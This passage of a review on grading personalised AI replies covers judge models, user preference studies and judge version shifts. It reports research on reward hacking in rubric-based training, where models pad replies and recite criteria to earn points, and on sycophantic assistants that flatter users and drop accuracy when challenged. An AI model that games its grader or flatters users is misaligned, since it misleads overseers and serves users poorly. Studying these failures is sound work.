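| Size of the judge | Matches people's choices | Average score it gives |
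|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 48% | 0.94 |
| 32 billion parameters | 73% | 0.44 |

The smallest judge did no better than guessing and gave almost every reply close to full marks. An evaluator who changed judges between two tests could therefore see scores rise or fall sharply even if the assistant stayed the same.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about separate criteria in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They tested five grading methods with five models on four benchmarks graded by experts. A single, plain rubric prompt worked best. It reduced the average error, as a share of the scoring scale, by 9 to 25 percentage points, and in several cases the grades were at least as accurate as those of non-experts.

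Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. Having a model write the grading prompt or using software to optimise it also did worse, partly because these methods overfitted to artificial test data. Dev and colleagues suggest, though, that going through an itemised list may help with small models and long lists of criteria.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* helps explain the conflict, because it separates two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether to use an overall score or separate criteria. The other is whether to put those criteria in one call or several. The table shows Kendall's tau between models and people who judged how well replies followed instructions:

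| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Separate criteria, all in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Separate criteria, one call each | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Separate criteria, one call each, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Models agreed with people far more when they judged each criterion in a separate call than when they judged all the criteria in one call, where they said "yes" too often. Agreement was higher still for overall scores, which fits RAND's finding. This last comparison is rough, because the first two rows measure agreement with people's overall scores and the others measure agreement with their verdicts on each criterion.

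If an evaluator still needs separate verdicts, for example to apply a hard check, these results favour a separate call for each criterion, at least with older judges. GroupAssistBench and FinResearchBench II got much better agreement with all the criteria in one call, so newer judges may handle long lists better. Neither tested separate calls.

### Examples, quotations and calibration

Examples don't help every judge. In the same study of rubric changes, models also graded school essays. For word choice, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.439 with all the criteria in one call and 0.452 with a separate call for each. Adding examples and background information to the separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507.

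The examples may need to closely match what the judge is grading. The example essays answered the same question as the essay being graded. In the instruction-following test, the examples came with different criteria, and adding them to separate calls made little difference.

An evaluator can also require the judge to quote the words that support each verdict. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combine this with two other measures in a method called RULERS:

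1. A model turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, which the judge then uses for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and gives evidence from the text. Where possible, a program checks that the evidence is really there.
3. A statistical model learns from 200 texts graded by people how to convert the judge's marks into scores on the human scale. This step is called calibration.

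With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement with human scores was as follows, measured by weighted kappa:

| Method | School essays | Summaries | Essays by learners of English | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| Plain prompt with calibration | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
| RULERS without evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Full RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |

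Requiring evidence raised agreement in all four cases, by 0.02 to 0.05, though each gain is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement on the two sets of essays came from the checklist and calibration together. Hong and colleagues tested only older judges. With the two Llama models, RULERS wasn't the best method for summaries.

Quotations also let a person check a verdict quickly. For example, a judge can quote "serves two" to show that a reply plans for two people. When a reply meets the criterion "No suggested dish contains peanuts", there is nothing to quote, so it makes more sense to ask for a quotation when the judge reports a fault. To report peanuts, the judge would have to quote the ingredient. This might prevent some of the false alarms in GroupAssistBench, where the judge didn't have to give evidence.

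A free-form explanation is harder to check automatically than a quotation, and asking for one doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Han and Kim also tried HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation as well as a verdict. Its macro F1 against the physicians' majority was 0.62, compared with 0.68 for their own prompt. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the explanation may not have caused the lower score.

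Calibration is hard to use with personalised rubrics because it needs many human grades on the same scale. An evaluator is unlikely to have 200 graded replies to Ines's request for Friday's dinner. Calibrating criteria that many users share, such as whether a recipe is easy to follow, would be more practical, but the result would reflect an average user's idea of "easy", which may differ from Ines's.

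## Whether a high score means the user is better served

Even if every grader gives a baked trout recipe full marks on Ines's rubric, she might still wish the assistant had suggested something else. The graders' agreement shows that they read the rubric's five criteria the same way, but those may be the wrong criteria for judging what serves her.

The user could say whether a reply served them better, but evaluators seldom have access to the user. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) argue in *ExPerT* that only the person who wrote a request can reliably judge a personalised reply, and that bringing the same people back for every new study is impractical. Evaluators therefore tend to rely on models or other people. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, looked at 31 papers on personalisation from a major language-technology conference in 2025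 and found that only two ran studies with real end users.

### People judging replies based on their own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which users judged the replies themselves. Its 87 participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of their recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 reply twice, once with the memories and once without. Participants saw the two replies side by side and chose the one they would rather receive.

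The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to personalise. Conservative instructions allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, while aggressive ones told the model to always look for a connection to the user's life. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgments:

| Instructions | Preferred the reply without memory | Preferred the reply with memory | About the same |
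|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

Under ordinary instructions, people showed no clear overall preference between replies with and without memory, as the difference was small enough to be chance. Under aggressive instructions, they preferred the reply without memory by almost 15 points, which fits the findings on over-personalisation.

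These percentages don't show how often memory helps in everyday use. A model had screened each person's queries and kept the 15 for which memory changed the reply most. Across all queries, "about the same" would probably have been a much more common answer.

The results also varied by model. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without it (59.5% to 30.7%). The exact figures may be unreliable, because no weighted average of the three models' published results gives the overall figures of 38.7% and 41.9%.

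One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The reply that used memory suggested starting at noon, when this person is usually most productive. The other reply gave a more general plan, and the participant rated it much better without saying why. An evaluator writing a rubric from this person's records might well have awarded points for mentioning noon.

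### Judge models favoured memory too often

The researchers tested automatic evaluators on the 291 pairs in which a participant had called one reply "much better". Participants chose the reply with memory in 45.0% of these pairs. GPT-5.2, used as a judge and shown the query, the memories and both replies, chose it in 67.2%. Skywork, a reward model (a model trained on human choices to score replies), chose it in 81.1%.

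When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, that figure fell to 19.6%, although the replies hadn't changed. Skywork apparently gave the higher score to whichever reply fitted the memories in its input.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports a similar bias at an earlier stage. Three people and five models decided which facts about a user should influence the reply to a request. Each person marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. The same people later judged 54.6% of personalised replies to be no better than generic ones. However, they didn't know the users, so their verdicts are also guesses about what someone else would want.

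### Learning criteria and weights from people's choices

The researchers then used the participants' choices to work out what a rubric should contain:

1. A model read ten comparisons, including which reply each person had chosen, and proposed ten criteria that might explain the choices. It did this five times with different comparisons.
2. A model merged the overlapping proposals. In one run, this left 12 criteria, of which three concerned memory and nine concerned other qualities, such as length.
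3. Each pair of replies received a value for every criterion, from a simple count or from a judge model.
4. A statistical model learned how much weight to give each criterion in order to predict people's choices.

The last step uses this formula:

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

Here p is the probability that the person prefers the reply with memory, each x is the value for one criterion, and each w is its weight. The constant b accounts for any general preference for or against memory, and σ turns the total into a probability. Most of the values compare the two replies. For example, the value for headings is positive if the reply with memory has more headings.

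These five criteria had the largest weights when the researchers fitted the formula to all 291 pairs:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The reply with memory has more headings | +0.646 |
| The reply with memory is longer | +0.571 |
| The memories are relevant to the query | +0.386 |
| The evidence justifies the reply's assumptions about the user | +0.323 |
| The reply assumes more about the user than the query establishes | −0.201 |

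The values are on a common scale, so the weights can be compared directly. If the difference in headings rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, the odds that the person prefers the reply with memory are multiplied by e^0.646, or about 1.9.

To test the method, the researchers repeatedly learned criteria and weights from some participants and predicted the choices of others:

| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
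|---|---|
| Always pick the reply without memory | 55.0% |
| Judge model without criteria | 58.1% |
| Judge model with the learned criteria | 59.6% |
| Learned weights, memory criteria only | 62.5% |
| Learned weights, other criteria only | 67.0% |
| Learned weights, all criteria | 72.8% |

The paper's introduction gives 59.6% for the judge without criteria, but the results table lists that figure for the judge with criteria. Either way, the criteria barely helped until the researchers also learned how to weight them. The judge's instructions may be part of the reason, because they ruled out preferring a reply just for being longer, and length was one of the best predictors of what people chose.

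The 55.0% baseline also makes the learned weights look better than they should. The published counts imply that a rule based only on which model wrote the replies could have predicted about 64% of the choices. Choosing that rule after seeing the results gives it an advantage, but it would still have predicted more of the choices than either judge.

These weights are the same for everybody, unlike the rubrics that PARL learns for each user. They also describe what people responded to, which may not be what an evaluator should reward. A rubric built from them would give Ines's assistant credit for adding headings. It would penalise peanuts only if the comparisons had included similar mistakes and participants had rejected them.

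### Asking the same people again

Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called one reply "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". All three percentages are rough because so few people took part.

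One explanation is that people have stable preferences but don't always choose in line with them. If each choice matched a person's underlying preference 80% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, two choices would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Another explanation is that the preferences changed. Someone who wants a detailed plan on Monday may want a quick answer on Thursday. Two rounds of judging aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

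On either explanation, no fixed rubric could predict every choice a person makes. The researchers describe their model's 72.8% accuracy as close to the 73.9% consistency of people's strong preferences, but a model may be able to exceed 73.9%. If people have stable preferences and make independent mistakes, 73.9% consistency means that each choice matches the underlying preference about 85% of the time, so a model that knew those preferences could predict about 85% of the choices.

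The repeat test covered overall choices, not individual criteria, so there could still be a "true" rubric for part of what a person wants. Ines might prefer trout one day and risotto the next, but she never wants peanuts, so her rubric can be strict about the allergy and accept either dish. When two replies differ only in ways she might judge differently on another day, a small gap between their scores means very little.

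### Can strangers stand in for the user?

Strangers can agree closely with a judge model about which reply is better personalised. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students compared replies using a profile of the user, and a judge model matched their majority choice in 90.14% of cases. When users judged replies for themselves, GPT-5.2 matched their choices only 58.1% of the time. The two tests used different replies and different judges, so the gap does not precisely measure what strangers miss. The 90.14% figure shows only that the model and the students interpreted the profiles similarly.

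Strangers don't always agree with each other, either. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of people guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, or answered "about the same". They gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189.

Balepur and colleagues found problems that only the user may notice. They built a system that reads papers chosen by a researcher, infers a profile, and writes reports to suit that person. It did well on automatic measures with simulated users. When 21 real researchers tried it with their own papers and questions, they were satisfied with 73% of what they rated, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the automatic measures had missed. For example, some profiles took a claim that fitted one paper and applied it to all of the researcher's work.

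Balepur and colleagues then described these faults to four judge models and asked them to predict whether each user would be satisfied. None did better than always giving the more common answer. Even with a good list of possible faults, the judges couldn't predict which ones would bother a particular person.

### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

Users are the best judges of what they like, but they may like a reply that doesn't help them. The most direct evidence comes from *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), in which 126 people used step-by-step plans from language models to answer 300 questions. They were about as successful with plans they disliked as with plans they preferred. Features such as brevity strongly predicted which plans people preferred, but not which ones helped.

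A more worrying possibility is that flattery raises the score. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated replies that took their side about 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't, although such replies can make people less willing to repair a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

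Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found opposing evidence. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money, some after talking to an AI model. When the researchers instructed the model to be more flattering than usual, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary model tended to support whatever people were inclined to do, but it still made their answers somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

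Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help explain the conflict, because they tested assistants both more and less flattering than an ordinary one. All were versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions:

| Assistant | Accuracy after being challenged |
|---|---|
| Instructed to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
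| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% |
| Very flattering | 8.7% |

In conversations about policy, 200 people rated the accurate assistant lower than the ordinary one, by about 0.8 points for respect and about 0.6 for satisfaction on a five-point scale. They rated the flattering assistants no higher than the ordinary one. Ordinary models may therefore already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, an assistant wouldn't get higher ratings by flattering users much more, but it could get lower ratings by correcting them more often.

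Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their results don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. When another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, the final emails didn't differ detectably in quality.

Ratings can also reflect what people expected. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, told some of their 162 participants that they were using a better or worse model than they really were. Changes in participants' opinions of the model depended on whether it met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, not on the quality of the work they produced with it.

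Good ratings also may not reflect personalisation or lasting benefit. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that, over five days of conversations about relationships, repeated use changed how useful and close an assistant felt more than personalisation did. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that, in a month-long trial, an assistant designed to build a relationship improved people's mood during conversations but had no lasting benefit for their wellbeing.

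### Who should write each criterion

If users' preferences are an imperfect guide, experts may need to write some of the criteria. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had people with and without clinical training read AI replies to distressed Reddit posts. The untrained raters noticed only 60% of the cases in which both clinically trained raters found that a reply endorsed the poster's view of events, such as who was to blame. Such an endorsement could leave someone more convinced of a harmful interpretation. But the untrained raters hadn't written the posts, so the result doesn't show what the posters would have noticed.

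An expert can help judge whether a response is safe, but the user knows better what she wants. A dietitian could tell the evaluator which sauces often contain peanut, and a recipe's safety doesn't depend on whether Ines approves of it. But the dietitian couldn't say whether Ines would find a recipe manageable after work or mind the assistant mentioning her debts. Ines should decide those criteria, and an evaluator who can't ask her should treat them as guesses about what she wants.

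Ines can judge some criteria better after dinner than before it. She might choose an elaborate menu on Wednesday and regret it on Friday evening. An evaluator could ask her afterwards whether she cooked the dish, how long it took and whether she would make it again, then check whether replies with higher scores led to better dinners. In the memory-preference experiment, people only chose which reply they would rather receive, so the results can't show whether following that reply left them better off.

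## Repeatability, cost and gaming, and ways to keep a fixed answer

Exact-match scoring of a saved reply to "What am I allergic to?" against the answer "peanuts" will give the same result today and in ten years. Regrading a saved reply about Friday's dinner with a rubric may give a different score, because a judge model applies the rubric and developers keep updating those models.

### When the judge changes

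*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of replacing a judge with its next version while changing nothing else. Three pairs of judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column shows how much of the old judge's top 30% dropped out of the top 30% under the new judge.

| Old and new judge | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
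|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of this turnover probably comes from randomness in the judges' output. The Mistral result is more serious, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Picking 30% of proposals at random would have replaced about 70% of the old selection, so 59% is fairly close to chance. The new judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so an evaluator who read only the explanations could easily have missed the problem.

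If a new judge is more lenient than the old one by a steady amount, the evaluator can adjust the old scores. If it ranks replies differently, the old replies need regrading. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang suggest checking for these differences before switching, with about 200 test calls on a fixed sample.

Two current judges can also rank the same models differently. Dixit and Hosseini had two judges grade the same replies to HealthBench Professional. With Qwen3.8 27B as the judge, GLM-5.2 scored 47.5% and Qwen3.8 27B scored 45.6%. With GLM-5.3 Flash as the judge, GLM-5.2 scored 47.6% and Qwen3.8 27B scored 48.2%. Each judge scored the other family's model higher, so self-preference can't explain the difference. But the gaps were small, and the judges agreed on which models came first and second, above these two.

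Scores from separate projects can differ by more. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way to build medical language models, reports that its judge scored one model 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than OpenAI's judge had, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. The gap depends on the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make the scores comparable.

A judge's labels can change even when the evaluator keeps the same judge. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, a Gemini judge labelled the same 150 answers twice, a day apart. The second time, it moved 24 of 75 answers out of the category "endorse". The likely cause was the program that sent the requests, which had updated itself and started adding about 520 tokens (word fragments) of its own text to each request.

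Some developers can change the model behind a name, so evaluators can regrade a few fixed items to check whether a judge's scores have shifted. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, did this by having every judge score the same 12 essays three times during data collection. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, fixed its judge before grading any of its replies, then repeated every result with a judge from another company.

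A stored answer makes the choice of judge matter much less. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive judge setups grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Reliability here is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between answers:

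| What the judges received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The official answer accounted for nearly all of the effect. Ines's dinner has no official answer, so grading it depends on her rubric's criteria. Lin didn't test the criteria without the official answer.

Memory tests with stored answers show the same stability. When *EvalMem* (2026) regraded seven systems on the recall test LoCoMo with a different judge, average accuracy moved by at most 0.6 points and the ranking stayed the same. Even so, published LoCoMo scores aren't strictly comparable, because papers use different judges. *Mem++* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, *LazyMem* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini with instructions to be lenient about wording.

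### What writing and grading cost

Rubrics usually need more verdicts than fixed answers, but they don't always take more work to write. The table compares OpenAI's SimpleQA with LaMP-QA, the test based on Stack Exchange posts. The LaMP-QA verdict count is an estimate based on the average number of aspects per question in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

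| | SimpleQA | LaMP-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,326 | 2,830 |
| Where the key came from | One person wrote each answer and another answered independently | Askers had already explained what they wanted, and a model extracted the aspects |
| Human check | A third person answered 1,000 questions | Two annotators rated the aspects for 100 questions |
| Verdicts for one test run | 4,326 | About 13,700 |

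LaMP-QA needed less new human work because the askers had already written their explanations for their own purposes. Rubrics written specifically for grading take much more work. RubricBench, for example, needed two annotators and a reviewer for every request. A personalised rubric also covers only one request from one person, while the stored answer "peanuts" works for any question about what Ines is allergic to.

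Exact match grades replies at almost no cost. A person spending a minute on each verdict would need about 229 hours to grade one LaMP-QA run with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for two judge models. At those prices, if each verdict used 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, grading the run would cost about $3 with GPT-4o-mini and $62 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

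That difference hardly matters for a single test, but it does when developers use rubrics for training. Each training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) involved grading 64 × 8 × 300 = 153,600 replies. Developers therefore tend to train with cheap judges. Lin found that expensive judges gave nearly the same scores as cheap ones, but those judges had official answers for most of the questions. Without such answers, a cheap judge can be a poor choice for training.

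### High scores for bad replies

Gaming a rubric means satisfying its wording without giving a good reply. For example, "Boil a trout for three hours and serve it to two people" would get full marks on Ines's rubric because it names a dish without meat or peanuts, plans for two and doesn't assume that she avoids fish.

An assistant is unlikely to suggest that recipe by accident, but training can make gaming common. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, a model writes several replies to each request, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. If there is an easy way to earn points, the model will probably learn to use it.

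Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite early signs of gaming from 2025, including an experiment in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own replies. In their own study, they distinguish two causes of gaming: a judge that gives undeserved credit and a rubric that leaves out something important.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its replies. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. They unanimously rejected 39% of these verdicts early in training and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

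A better judge didn't fix the rubrics, though. When the three stronger models used the rubrics to compare replies, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the replies on seven-point scales:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
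| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think this may be because about 90% of the rubric points rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. The evidence is a correlation, and no humans judged these replies.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, tests a different explanation, which is that adding up points lets a reply make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's replies to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

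They then trained Qwen3 4B with either the ordinary weighted sum or ProRubric, which groups related criteria and awards a group's points only if the reply meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Both scores below come from HealthBench. The first uses criteria written for each conversation, and the second uses physicians' shared criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

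| Model | Criteria for each conversation | Physicians' shared criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on a weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in the text. The ProRubric model met both in about half the length. Cutting the first model's replies by 42% didn't change its score on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the main problem. Even with ProRubric, the model did much worse on those criteria than before training.

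Ines's lines about meat, fish and peanuts could be grouped into one all-or-nothing criterion, although Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark authors to split such criteria. Separate criteria make it easier to see what a reply got wrong, but grouping them stops a model from scoring points by meeting only the easy ones.

Gaming doesn't always happen. In the same experiments, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's creative and professional writing in fewer than 2% of comparisons.

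### Other defences

Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some criteria at each training step, so that the same trick doesn't always earn a model points. When they trained Qwen3 8B on science rubrics without this defence, its score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%, although it kept scoring well with the training judge. With about half of the criteria left out at each step, the stronger judge's score for the model peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. The defence made the drop smaller, but stopping training at the peak would have helped more.

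A developer can look for the peak by having a second judge grade replies during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a way to find it without a second judge. The model writes replies with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric. In all four of their main training runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

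Grading with a judge from another model family can also reveal an inflated score. In *Judging the Judges*, a model trained with GPT-4o as its judge scored 33.5% on HealthBench when GPT-4o-mini graded it, but 28.5% when a judge from another family graded the same replies. The score of the best model trained with several judges dropped by less than one point with the same change of judge.

Other researchers change the rubric or how it affects the reward:

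- Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some qualities got worse as the total score rose. They make replies compete on each quality separately, so that a quality with many criteria doesn't dominate.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.
- Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, keep the reward for a correct maths answer separate from the rubric reward for each step. With an earlier method, the model got stuck rechecking its work in 48.1% of attempts at a competition, because the rubric rewarded visible effort. The new method cut this to 26.5%.

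A fixed answer limits gaming in the maths example because rechecking can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. But it also hides bad reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong.

None of these experiments tested gaming of personalised rubrics. A model would most likely game them by reciting facts about the user, especially when the judge gives credit only for facts stated in the reply.

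### Why rubrics must stay hidden

Salemi and Zamani's best method predicts which aspects an asker wants covered and then writes a reply. To test the effect of showing a model the rubric, they gave Qwen 2.5 the real aspects from LaMP-QA's rubrics instead of predicted ones.

The reported gains of 155% to 208% can't be percentage increases, because LaMP-QA scores can't exceed 1 and the method already scored between 0.35 and 0.52, depending on the subject. The figures make sense if the new scores were 155% to 208% of the old ones, a rise of 55% to 108%.

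A leaked answer key similarly undermines a factual test. If a developer trained Ines's assistant on the key, it could correctly answer "peanuts" without looking at her history, so the answer would no longer be evidence of memory.

A leaked rubric may improve the replies too, because it contains information about what the user wants. But Ines won't give her assistant a list of criteria before asking about Friday, so the score wouldn't show how well the assistant would do for her. A developer who had seen the rubric would also know what it leaves out, such as how long to cook a trout.

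Training a model with rubrics for some questions can still improve its answers to others. Qiu and colleagues let one copy of a model see the rubrics for LaMP-QA's training questions, and trained a second copy, which couldn't see them, to write more like the first. On new questions with hidden rubrics, Qwen 2.5 7B's average score rose from 0.428 to 0.536. When it was trained with rubrics from the wrong questions, it scored 0.425. This is a fair test of whether the model learned to anticipate what people want, though only a judge model measured the improvement.

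### Multiple choice

An evaluator could turn Ines's request into a question with one right answer:

> Which dinner would suit Ines and her sister on Friday?
> A. Noodles in peanut sauce
> B. Roast chicken
> C. Beef stew
> D. Baked trout

The first version of PersonaMem, introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), uses this format to test whether models can track changing preferences. According to *PersonaVLM* (2026), it has 589 questions with shorter histories and 2,728 with longer ones. Some require recalling facts, and others require new ideas or recommendations. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) shifts to preferences that users imply rather than state, and includes more than 20,000 preferences in total.

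Multiple choice is as cheap and repeatable to grade as exact match, and it can test whether a model applies a preference to a new situation. But it doesn't test whether the assistant would have thought of a suitable dinner itself. Choosing D doesn't show that the assistant would explain the recipe well or avoid mentioning Ines's debts.

Guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time, and the wording of the options can give the answer away, as *TransMem* found with some PersonaMem questions. Jiang and colleagues had to grade full replies in the third version to measure over-personalisation, because a model that only picks a letter has no chance to say too much.

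### Reference facts and coded checks

Grading against a list of reference facts, such as Ines's allergy, her change of diet and her sister's visit, lets the assistant write freely. It also allows partial credit and keeps the score clearly linked to the user's history. But the response "You're allergic to peanuts, you eat fish now and your sister is coming" includes all three facts without suggesting a dinner. The list also gives the judge no reason to mark down bad advice that accompanies the right facts.

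Coded checks compare text or numbers, as exact match does. A program can check that a recipe serves two, takes less than an hour and lists no peanuts. These checks are as repeatable as exact match and cost almost nothing, so they make good hard checks. They work best if the assistant provides a separate ingredient list, because a search of the whole reply for "peanut" would wrongly reject a reply that says "This recipe contains no peanuts".

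Coded checks can't assess whether a dinner sounds pleasant or a recipe makes sense, and a score based on them can rise while replies get worse. Jumle (2026) found this in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, which tests an unusual way to store what a user has said. The method saves the change that a user's message causes in a model's internal activity, then adds that change back in a later conversation. As Jumle made the effect stronger, replies seemed to fit the user's preferences better because a score based on word lists kept rising. But at that strength, a judge model rated 61% of the smaller model's replies incoherent.

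### Using code to check a judge

Jumle's study, published in October 2026, also shows how a coded check can catch a bad judge model. Several judge models graded whether later replies correctly used stored facts, such as that the user's dog is called Pepper.

Jumle searched for the stored word in every reply that a judge credited with using a fact, since a reply can't use the name "Pepper" without containing it. The word was missing from 48% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B credited, compared with 1% for three other judges. Llama credited 92% of all replies about facts, while the others credited 16–26%.

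Jumle's conclusions leave out one judge, Llama. The main finding about facts is that the method almost never lets a model use them properly, and this held under every judge except Llama. Jumle excluded Llama only after Llama's results were known, and no person graded the replies, so the test doesn't prove that the remaining judges were right.

The string search couldn't have replaced the judges. When Jumle asked for the dog's name, one reply began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". It contains the right word, but a competent judge would see that it doesn't answer the question.

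The same check would work for Ines if a judge gave a reply credit for naming her sister. It would be less reliable for her peanut allergy, because a reply could say "groundnuts" or suggest a safe dinner without mentioning peanuts.
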